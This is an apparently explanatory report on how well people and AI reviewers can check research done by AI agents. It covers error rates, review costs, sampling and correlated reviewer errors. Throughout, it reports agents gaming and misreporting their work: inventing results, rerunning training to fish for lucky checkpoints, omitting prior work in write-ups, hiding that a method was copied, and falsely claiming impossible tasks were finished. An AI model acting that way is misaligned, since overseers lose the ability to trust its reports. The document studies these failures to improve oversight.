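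However, AI reviewers had already raised many of the same objections. In its final review of the detector paper, the agent noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics does not show that every approach would fail. The AI reviews listed serious and trivial complaints together, and the agents responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. One outside reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited this in their final reports. The authors' main advantage over the AI reviewers was therefore that they knew which flaws were fatal.

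On five occasions a subordinate agent invented or misrepresented a result. The lead agent, which had instructions to double-check subordinates' work, caught each of these smaller errors before it reached the authors.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew an AI system had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. Cong Lu, who helped create AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system, thinks software with firmer constraints would easily have prevented some of the failures, according to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese translation of a Nature news article. To test whether the software caused the failures, the team had GPT-5.6 Sol repeat the detector project in OpenAI's own framework. It found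 and used a real dataset, which was an improvement, but spent its $3,000 in just over two days and again produced nothing substantially new.

### What agents claimed in InnovationEval

Epoch AI's InnovationEval, published in October 2026, also sets agents a problem that people have already solved, but compares the results numerically. Agents must invent a new technique for improving a trained language model. The human solution is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

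Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But its method slowed training considerably, and with equal training time the part that counted achieved only 15 per cent. That improvement also seems to have come from copying earlier methods the model had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

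Their write-ups gave a different impression. Fable 5 claimed an improvement that had come from random variation. Both models had relied on the repeated training runs described earlier, and their working notes show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 called its repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model during training). Both write-ups explained their new mechanisms at length, although the mechanisms did very little, but barely mentioned the existing work behind them.

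The problem with the write-ups was what they left out. Owen and Bye do not think the write-ups were directly untrue, and a reader who checked every sentence might have found nothing false. Owen and Bye also leave open whether the agents meant to cheat, were confused or behaved incoherently.

The agents in the shadow evaluations behaved better in this respect. Seven of eleven collaborators had predicted that those agents would cherry-pick their results, but the log review found no sign of it. The tasks may explain some of the difference. Agents in InnovationEval had to score higher than an existing method, which they could do through lucky reruns, whereas agents in the shadow evaluations had to write a paper good enough to pass review. This is only a guess, since there were just three projects in all.

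InnovationEval's main weakness is that it compares agents with a single human method. The result also depends on how Epoch adjusted the scores, as the difference between 35 and 15 per cent shows.

### 936 studies in twelve weeks

A much larger experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 on alphaXiv, a platform for publishing and discussing preprints. Thirty-five laboratories ran 936 agents, which wrote 936 studies with code and data attached. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models, and most of the studies trained or tested open language models of modest size. Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues reported the results in a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, and Maier (2026) gives the fullest summary in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

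People chose the topics and set the budgets, but they were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories reported how much they had intervened, and that nobody has fully verified those reports.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly withdrew or amended a claim before publication, making 32 corrections in total. Agents were also willing to report failure, since only 22.6 per cent of all the studies supported their main hypothesis. The corrections show that agents can find their own errors, but not how many errors they missed.

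One error that often survived was treating a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 per cent did this. Suppose the copy-removing filter really adds two points, but the experiment's standard error is 1.5 points. The gain would then fail to reach significance about 73 per cent of the time. An agent that took each such result as proof that the filter does nothing would be wrong in most runs, even if it ran every experiment perfectly.

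Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case, they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

To compare the quality of the work with that of people, two Gemini models graded 202 of the agents' papers and similar human preprints without seeing who had written them. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives these average scores out of 10:

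| Criterion | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported that the agents had produced more rigorous research than people, but according to Maier, their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replicating results. The other 34 laboratories' papers did not differ significantly from the human ones.

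The judges also read only the text, so they could reward a convincing description of an experiment without knowing whether the code matched it. As a simple check, the researchers gave 21 text-only AI judges papers with scrambled words, and all 21 failed. The high score the judges gave the papers for matching claims to evidence is hard to reconcile with the reviews in the agents' own journal, where AI referees flagged exaggerated claims in about three-quarters of submissions.

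The judges found only a small difference in novelty, but a more detailed comparison of work on continual learning (teaching a model new material without making it forget the old) found a much larger one. Of 166 human papers, 90 per cent introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a problem, compared with 20 per cent of 125 studies by agents. A fix that beat the strongest existing method appeared in 76 per cent of the human papers and 11 per cent of the agents' studies. But the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, which favour novelty, so the gap between agents and typical researchers is probably smaller.

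### False claims that the work is done

An agent can also be wrong about whether it did the task at all. Companies measure this with impossible coding tasks, where the only honest answer is that the task can't be done. Bowkis and colleagues cite rates from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent.

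One of these figures counts attempts to cheat and the other counts false reports, so comparing them does not show which model is more honest. GPT-5.5's 29 per cent is the share of impossible tasks that it reports as finished. The share of its success reports that are false depends on how many of its tasks are impossible. If it received 100 tasks, completed 90 and found the other ten impossible, it would wrongly report about three of those ten as finished, and about 3 per cent of its 93 success reports would be false. If 50 of the 100 tasks were impossible and it completed the rest, more than a fifth of its success reports would be false.

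An overseer therefore has to know both how often agents fail and how often they misreport a failure. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded on 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks. If they reported 29 per cent of their failures as successes, about one in four reports of success would be false. This is only an illustration, since those tasks were not impossible and agents may describe ordinary failures more honestly.

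Newer models still have this problem. According to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026), OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that it sometimes cheats. METR had difficulty measuring the same model's abilities, which shows how much cheating can affect a result.

### Are people any better?

Human researchers make serious mistakes too, and a project in economics allows a rough comparison. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs Autonomous Policy Evaluation, in which AI agents use public data to study the effects of government policies. He and his colleague Olaf Willner had an AI verifier check 1,000 of the agents' papers. It found errors in every paper and at least one severe error in 842 of them. Some of these severe errors invalidated the paper's main result.

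The Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, looked for a comparable error rate in human research. Its partner Refine, a company that checks research, picked 100 papers at random from those that five leading economics journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. Several AI models examined the papers, and a human reviewer checked them for serious errors. They found 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error.

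The Economist warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable, so they do not establish that agents make serious errors eight times as often as people. Different systems did the checking and may have applied different standards for severity. A person reviewed the errors flagged as serious in the human papers but not in the agents' papers, and may have dismissed some false alarms.

False alarms alone probably don't explain the gap. If the verifier caught every paper with a severe error but also flagged half of the sound ones, the true share of flawed papers would be about 68 per cent instead of 84. For the true share to be 10 per cent, the verifier would have to flag more than 80 per cent of sound papers.

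Selection may matter more, because the human papers had passed review at leading journals, while the agents' papers came straight from the project. Suppose that 40 of every 100 human drafts contain a grave error, and that a journal accepts nine of the 60 sound drafts and one of the 40 flawed ones. Then 10% of accepted papers would contain a grave error, compared with 40% of drafts. A fair test would give unreviewed drafts by people and agents to the same checkers, without telling them who wrote which.

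Agents might do better on such a test. In another study that The Economist describes, Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI systems redo 48 social science papers from the raw data and a description of the methods. When the results differed from the originals, the AI systems and the human authors were responsible about equally often. With better models, the human authors were responsible for a larger share of the discrepancies. However, the task resembles the engineering that agents already do well, and the human authors had chosen the questions and methods.

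None of these figures gives an error rate for AI research. The economics papers show that a pipeline can produce a thousand papers, most of them unsound. Yanagizawa-Drott's project carries a warning not to use its papers as evidence for policy.

### How the errors came to light

Running code exposed errors that a reader of the paper would have missed. In the last week of the alphaXiv experiment, one laboratory founded a journal with agents as authors, editors and referees. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. These are shares of criticisms, not of papers, so they do not mean that half of the studies were wrong.

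Recalculating the reported numbers exposed much less. When agents recomputed main findings from the saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested. The numbers were usually right, and the mistakes were in what the authors concluded from them. To find those mistakes, someone had to think of a specific objection and write a new test for it. A new experiment also showed that the weak-to-strong method gained almost nothing in Anthropic's production system.

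Reviewers caught errors best when they could see more than the paper. While the journal's referees were out of credits, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions and within 15 minutes found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to verify, another gave the model the functions it was meant to discover, and the third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, the submission's accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 per cent, which was no longer statistically significant.

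Referees who saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the corrected papers discussed the limitation.

Logs also revealed what the write-ups left out, including Fable 5's repeated runs in InnovationEval. Finding such problems can take a long time. Nihar Shah, a co-author of the study by Luo and colleagues, said it took "a lot of sleuthing" to establish that two automated research systems had invented results and hidden their worse runs, according to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that its team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs from the shadow evaluations.

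Some errors came to light only because the judges already knew the answer. Epoch's reviewers could tell that GPT-5.6 Sol's gain was small because they knew how much SDPO had achieved. They later tested GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. Astra scored higher than any other model, though still below SDPO, by partly rebuilding SDPO. It did not say in its write-up that it had done this. The reviewers recognised the method because they had chosen the paper, and they also found that Astra had searched for "SDPO" in the code it started from.

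Overseers of new research have no such answer to compare with. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been working on an unsolved problem for a company, the company's managers would have seen a modest gain and a detailed explanation of a new mechanism, with nothing to suggest that a much larger gain was possible. Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University found a related limit in economic theory. He concluded that AI makes it easier to check a suspected flaw but cannot yet reliably replace the human judgement that locates it.

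## What does checking cost?

Checking automated research can cost more than producing it. In the shadow evaluations, where agents tackled the questions behind two unpublished papers, the evaluators spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. At $150 an hour, the rate human researchers earned in Anthropic's study of alignment failures, that reading would cost more than $15,000. The agents' model time cost less than $6,000, including a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol but not counting GPUs.

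Checking also takes computing time and delays other work. It depends on skills that people may lose if they leave most of the work to agents.

### Expert hours

OpenAI's spending on agents gives a rough idea of how much there is to check. OpenAI reports that in October 2026 its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000.

| Daily agent use per researcher | Mid-August | September | October |
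|---|---|---|---|
| Median | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The September figures are from TechRadar. All amounts use the prices outside customers pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be lower. In its September report, OpenAI counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers had run at least four agents at once, and over a tenth had run at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

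If the work to be checked grew in step with spending, a reviewer who could just keep up with a median researcher's agents in September would have got through about 63 per cent of their work in October. But spending can grow much faster than finished work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company where monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while code changes per developer rose only about 1.7 times. Agents also use up money on failed attempts, reading files and watching training runs.

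Code review gives a more direct measure of expert attention. On most shared software projects, a programmer submits each change as a "pull request", which colleagues can comment on before someone merges it into the main code. Bodkin and colleagues analysed pull requests from 224 organisations with prominent open-source AI projects, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. Among the 337 regular contributors they followed, median output rose from about 6,300 lines of code a quarter to 17,700. Contributors with no detectable AI use also submitted more than twice as much code as before, though some of them probably used AI tools that leave no trace.

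By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36 per cent as many comments per thousand lines on changes made with AI as they had on all changes in early 2024, and 46 per cent as many on the rest. Both percentages are relative to the same early-2024 rate because Bodkin and colleagues detected no AI-written changes in that period.

Much of this fall comes from the size of the changes. The last two rows of this table follow from the monthly totals that Bodkin and colleagues publish:

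| Merged changes that a person reviewed | Early 2024 | June 2026, AI detected | June 2026, no AI detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Average lines per change | 366 | 772 | 603 |
| Comments per change | 1.45 | 1.11 | 1.10 |

Reviewers wrote about a quarter fewer comments on each change, and each change was much longer. The line count includes automatically generated files, which nobody would normally read line by line. If these files account for most of the extra lines, reviewers may understand the changes almost as well as before. But if the extra lines are new training code, each line gets less than half the discussion it used to.

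Fewer comments do not necessarily mean less understanding. A reviewer may study a change carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. An AI reviewer may already have pointed out the obvious mistakes, or the author may have settled the difficult questions with an agent. Bodkin and colleagues treat the comment rate only as a reason to look more closely, which is partly why they propose auditing what people understand.

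The share of changes that got any human review was steadier, staying near 80 per cent for changes without detected AI use. It was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes made with AI, but this gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues gave more weight to projects with more core contributors. Only about 20 per cent of changes from the 42 accounts that submitted in bulk got human review in June 2026. Nobody knows how closely the review of AI companies' private code follows these patterns.

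### What stable merge and revert rates show

He and colleagues studied a company whose chief technology officer asked engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. AI's contribution to the rise is uncertain because developers chose how much to use it. The researchers' main estimate is that AI use multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5 and that company-wide changes accounted for the rest of the rise.

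The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many as before without comment. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

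Despite this, He and colleagues found little change in the usual signs of quality. The share of pull requests that were merged fell gradually from 91 to 85 per cent, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. In the two weeks after a developer's AI-written change was merged, the developer was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature to the same project.

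These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If a large share of the new code had broken the company's product, engineers would have had to undo it. But the merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers approve most changes without comment or let software approve them, and the revert rate misses faults that nobody has noticed.

The revert rate can stay the same while more faults go undetected. Suppose 4 per cent of merged changes used to contain a serious fault, and people found and reverted half of them. If 8 per cent were now faulty and people found only a quarter, the revert rate would still be 2 per cent, but the share of changes with an undetected fault would have risen from 2 to 6 per cent. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects and code that is hard to maintain. They cite earlier studies that found quality problems in AI-written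 code, and an experiment that found it was no harder for later developers to change.

People have fewer chances to notice a fault in research code than in a company's product, where customers complain if a feature breaks. The evaluation script in the weather forecasting project made every error 41 per cent too large, which was easy to miss because all the comparisons still looked right. A stable revert rate would therefore be weaker evidence of quality at an AI laboratory than at this company.

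### Computing

How much computing a check takes depends mostly on whether it requires retraining models. In the filtering project, recalculating the two-point gain from saved scores would take a few minutes on a laptop. Rerunning the experiment means retraining all ten models, and replicating it from scratch also means writing a new filter and getting it to work.

At the scale of ordinary research papers, this is affordable. A full run of PaperBench costs $832, or about $42 for each paper that agents try to rebuild. Projects that try to answer a question from scratch cost more. Each shadow evaluation had a model budget of $3,000, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment cost $18,000. These costs cover attempts, whether or not they succeed.

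Repeating a large training run is another matter. The computing needed to train a language model grows roughly with the size of the model multiplied by the amount of text. A model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much text, therefore needs about 10,000 times as much computing. Suppose that each small model in the filtering project takes 80 GPU-hours, and that a GPU-hour costs $3. These are invented but plausible figures, and they give the following costs:

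| Check | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun all ten small models | 800 | $2,400 |
| Replicate with new code, including ten trial runs | 1,600 | $4,800, plus the programming |
| Train one large model | 800,000 | $2.4 million |
| Train five large models with the filter and five without | 8 million | $24 million |

A company would probably not spend $24 million to test whether one filter still helps in a large model. It would more likely train a single large model with the filter and see whether the scores looked good. The overseer would then have nothing to compare that model with, even though the claim about the large model matters most.

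A partial rerun is cheaper. If the company saved copies of the large model during training, an overseer could start from one of them, repeat 1 per cent of the run for about $24,000 and compare the result with the next saved copy. The comparison would show whether the company ran that part of the training as it claimed, but not whether the filter helped.

Companies also use computing power to monitor their agents automatically. A Ukrainian news article, *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, attributes to OpenAI an estimate that monitoring can take about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If that second-hand figure applied to the median researcher's agents, monitoring would add about $480 a day, the cost of a little over three hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour. Companies therefore have a strong reason to let AI systems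 do the checking where they can.

### Delay

In He and colleagues' study of one company, AI-written changes took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. The whole process, from first draft to merging or rejection, took 22 per cent longer. Reviewers left slightly more comments on the AI-written changes but did not send them back more often. The true delay may be greater, because the company began approving some changes automatically late in the study, which shortened the average wait.

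Some open-source projects avoid the delay by skipping the review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that changes people made with AI were accepted faster than changes made by people alone or AI alone, but 79 per cent of the accepted ones had no review or comment from anyone else. Bodkin and colleagues found far more review in prominent AI projects, so habits differ widely between projects.

Waiting times can rise steeply even before reviewers fall behind. Suppose a team can review ten results a day on average, and results arrive at random and take varying amounts of time to review. In the standard model of such a queue, a result takes on average 1/(10 − a) days to get through, where a is the average number arriving per day. Increasing arrivals from eight to nine and a half a day, which is less than a fifth, raises that time from half a day to two days. Above ten a day, the backlog grows for as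 long as the pace continues. At twelve a day, about 100 results would be waiting after 50 working days.

While a result waits to be checked, the team can either stop or carry on as though it were correct. Carrying on saves time if the result is correct, but if it isn't, the team has to redo everything it built on it. Stopping may waste less computing time than it seems to, because researchers usually have other uses for the computers. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. OpenAI reports that in the following week the GPUs allocated to training Astra-class models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by a further 59.2 per cent. Work on other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity, so the restriction left few GPUs idle, though the company may have valued the replacement work less.

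### Checking a sample

An overseer who cannot check everything can check a random sample. Suppose that a share p of all results is faulty. A randomly chosen result is sound with probability 1 − p, so n of them are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have at least a probability c of finding a faulty one, the overseer needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be no more than 1 − c. The number of checks is therefore

n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p),

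rounded up. If 5 per cent of results are faulty and the overseer wants a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, that means 45 checks. A reviewer who recognises only half of the faults in front of them finds one with probability p/2 per check, and needs 91.

| Share of results that are faulty | Checks if the reviewer sees every fault | Checks if the reviewer sees half |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 18 |
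| 10% | 22 | 45 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,605 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of results. Forty-five are enough whether the agents have produced 1,000 results or 100,000, so sampling suits a pipeline whose output keeps growing.

The time each check takes still matters. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that 22 of their proposed audits would take about 1,000 hours, or roughly 45 hours each, because auditors have to study the work before questioning the people responsible. At that rate, 45 checks would take about 2,000 hours, around a year's work for one person. A reviewer who catches only half the faults would need two years.

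The calculation assumes that someone other than the agents or their team picks the results at random from the whole output, and that the checks are independent. But faults often cluster, for example when every result in a project depends on the same broken script. Suppose that in each project either all the results are faulty or none are, and that 5 per cent of projects are faulty. A reviewer who checks 15 results from each of three projects makes 45 checks but has only a 14 per cent chance of finding a fault, because three projects give only three independent chances.

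A reviewer's blind spots cause a similar problem. The figure of 91 assumes the reviewer has an even chance of spotting each fault. If they instead spot every coding error but never notice an unfair comparison, no number of checks will reveal one.

Sampling is good for detecting common faults. If 500 results out of 10,000 are faulty, 45 checks will probably find at least one of them, and the overseer can then look for the cause and correct the others. If the 45 checks find no faults, a fault rate above 5 per cent is unlikely, but several hundred faulty results could remain. That may be acceptable if each would waste only a day's work.

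Missing a faulty result is not acceptable if it would lead the company to release a dangerous model. If only one result among 10,000 has a serious fault, 45 random checks have a 0.45 per cent chance of including it. The overseer would have to check 9,000 results for a 90 per cent chance. People at Anthropic reportedly read about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged logs. If they picked those logs at random, they had a 92 per cent chance of including a problem present in 5 per cent of the flagged logs, but only a one in 2,000 chance of including any particular log.

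To find rare faults, an overseer needs to know where to look. Bodkin and colleagues suggest choosing work that shows warning signs, such as a sudden rise in output with few comments from reviewers. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 results show such signs, and there is an 80 per cent chance that the serious fault is among them. A random sample of 500 would have only a 5 per cent chance of including it. However, the signs must predict serious faults, and there may be little experience to show whether they do. The alternative is to check every result on which a dangerous decision depends, which is practical only if the overseer can tell which results those are.

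### Lost skill

A reviewer who gets worse at recognising faults has to make more checks, which takes more expert hours. At a fault rate of 5 per cent, a reviewer who recognises every fault needs 45 checks for a 90 per cent chance of finding one, while a reviewer who recognises only a quarter of them needs 184.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that as machines take over more of a job, the people in charge get less practice at it, so they are poorly prepared when they have to step in. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that this now applies to people who supervise AI agents.

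The most direct evidence comes from Shen and Tamkin's randomised experiments on developers learning a programming library. AI use weakened the abilities a reviewer needs, such as reading and debugging code.

How people use AI probably matters as much to their skills as whether they use it. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) looked for signs of AI assistance among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. These signs included more solutions that passed on the first attempt and fewer quick retries. Yao argues that skill suffers when AI replaces practice but may grow faster when AI adds to it. Two programmers who do equally good work with AI could therefore differ greatly in what they can do without it, so a company would have to test its reviewers without AI to learn whether they still have the skills.

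Most junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that they learned less deeply with AI than by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, juniors no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something, because AI had already answered. Something similar may be happening at OpenAI, where several teams used to hold regular sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. OpenAI presents this as saving time, which it surely does, but people may also have learned at the sessions how experiments go wrong.

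Other developers report that AI has widened their skills. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, and 36.9 per cent described doing work that had been beyond them before. Some said they had also learned new skills. These reports are evidence of what people can now produce with AI, but only weak evidence that they could judge the same work without it.

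None of these four studies tests experienced AI researchers before and after years of supervising agents, so the size of the loss among today's expert reviewers is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. A skilled person might take those shortcuts under time pressure and could stop if given more time, whereas lost knowledge takes longer to restore. The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. The harm there would appear later, when a company needs new reviewers and the juniors it trained have never had to find a bug by themselves.

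A company can pay to prevent some of this. Mitchell and colleagues recommend training people to recognise their own fatigue, rotating those who supervise agents, and setting aside work that maintains their expertise. If a researcher worked without agents every tenth day, the company would lose most of what those agents would have produced that day, about $2,400 worth at the median OpenAI researcher's October rate.

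## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A company that doesn't have enough expert time to check its agents' work can have other AI systems do some of the checking. It can use an AI reviewer, break a claim into smaller questions that a person can answer, or have two AI systems debate the claim in front of a human judge.

Suppose an agent develops a new training method and reports that it raised a model's score on an honesty test from 70 to 80 per cent. The test has 1,000 questions that the model can answer correctly, each paired with a message that encourages it to say something false. The agent concludes that the method makes models more honest, and the research lead has to decide whether to believe this.

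### An AI reviewer

The research lead gives another AI system, the reviewer, the paper, the code, the logs and a computer to run them on. The reviewer lists the paper's claims and reruns the scoring program to see whether the scores are 70 and 80 again. It searches the code for faults, such as test questions in the training data, and may retrain the model with new seeds. Then it lists its objections, and the research lead decides which ones matter. This works only if the reviewer finds faults that the agent missed and the research lead can tell serious objections from false alarms.

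Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. In all seven errors they missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This gap is serious because agents' write-ups can mislead by omitting information, as in InnovationEval.

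Litvak did not measure false alarms, and a system that objected to every sentence would have caught almost every inserted error. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (2026) compared flawed and clean versions of short test documents. Four models flagged 89 to 100 per cent of the inserted flaws but differed substantially in how often they also flagged the clean versions. A high detection rate therefore doesn't show that a reviewer can tell good work from bad. Reviews based only on the text can be cheap, though. According to Maier, the agents' journal on alphaXiv paid $52.65 for 1,408 of them, or less than four cents each.

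As in the alphaXiv experiment, AI reviewers do better when they run code or use other tools. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), changing the prompt led Claude Code to use its tools extensively. With the same model and tools, it then detected over 30 percentage points more of the planted errors. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists rated AI reviews of papers from the Nature journals and repeatedly praised them for finding problems in the code. One expert wrote that an AI reviewer had uncovered a bias that no one could have found from the manuscript alone. *FactReview* (2026) describes a reviewer that checks claims by running the paper's code. In its developers' own comparison on 300 papers, it ranked first among the systems tested on five of seven measures.

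In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) built this kind of review into a whole research pipeline. An agent chose a question and carried out a study on a laptop, a reviewer from another model family reran the study from its records, and the agent revised the paper. All five runs produced a paper whose results others could recompute. Outside AI reviewers judged the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop, but they read only the papers, so their verdict is weak evidence that the conclusions were right.

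### Finding a flaw and testing one

Toda (2026) asked AI models to check four published papers in economic theory in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* He had helped identify or correct an error in each, so he knew where the errors were. His cleanest test used Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has over 2,000 citations and contained an error that went uncorrected for more than 40 years. The correction appeared in May 2026, the month of the test, so the models had probably not seen it in training.

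Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all initially rated Tirole's result correct or essentially correct. Refine, a commercial checking tool, charged $50 and listed several issues, none of which looked serious to Toda. When he pointed ChatGPT Pro to the step he knew was wrong, it confirmed that the step did not follow and, after several more prompts, produced a counterexample with a complete proof. Toda is fairly confident that the model constructed the counterexample itself, because it differed from the published one and he had switched off web search.

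This test is the main basis for Toda's conclusion that AI makes it easier to test a suspected flaw but does not reliably locate one. The results on the other papers he tested support that conclusion less clearly. In two of them, ChatGPT Pro found a gap in the proof after his first prompt, which only named the proposition to check. However, corrections to those papers had been public since 2020 and 2023, and may have been in the model's training data. Toda also tested only four papers, which he chose for their known errors, and stronger models have appeared since June.

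Human referees had done no better. Ten reviewers and advisers evaluated one of the four papers before a journal published it, and Toda believes none of them read the proof. He thinks a competent person working with a leading model will probably outperform a typical referee. In the honesty project, a research lead who suspects that the scoring program counts refusals as honest answers could have an AI system test this with little effort, but asking only whether the paper is correct may produce a yes even if the suspicion is right.

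### When reviewers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is most useful if it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two reviewers each catch 70 of 100 faults. If their misses are independent, both miss 9 faults (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09). If their misses have correlation r, the share that both miss is 0.09 + 0.21r, where 0.21 is 0.3 × 0.7.

| Correlation between the reviewers' misses | Faults both miss, out of 100 | Faults the second reviewer adds |
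|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 21 |
| 0.21 | 13 | 17 |
| 0.39 | 17 | 13 |
| 0.60 | 22 | 8 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 |

The same calculation applies if the first "reviewer" is the agent that wrote the paper and corrected 70 of its own 100 mistakes. It can't detect the remaining 30, and a reviewer built on a similar model would probably miss many of them too.

The correlations in the table come from experiments in which language models judged answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have an average correlation r provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these ten provide about as much as 3.5. In up to 28 per cent of the paper's comparisons between two systems, one system looked significantly better only because the analysis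 ignored shared errors.

The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, with some pairs as high as 0.60, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. An overseer who took a unanimous verdict as proof would have been misled on each of these. The judges were doing short classification tasks, so the correlations for reviewers of research could be higher or lower. The errors caught by Litvak's reviewers overlapped only partly, since together the reviewers caught 22 more than the best one did alone.

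Models from different companies also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between more accurate models, and between models from the same developer. A stronger reviewer is therefore better overall, but the errors it still makes may be more similar to those of the agent it reviews. Combining strong judges can improve accuracy very little. The best three-judge panel in *SLMJury* (2026) was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge.

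To measure this overlap, researchers have to separate shared mistakes from shared knowledge, since two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time will usually agree because both are right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) proposes a similarity measure, CAPA, that corrects for accuracy and uses the probabilities models assign to their answers. Similarity distorts judging because a judge that shares a model's mistake marks that mistake as correct. A model can then score higher than others because it resembles the judge, even if its work is no better.

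Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that reviewers share before relying on a panel of them. In the honesty project, people could insert known faults into a few earlier studies and record which reviewers miss the same ones. This test would cover only the kinds of fault people thought to insert.

### Smaller questions for a person

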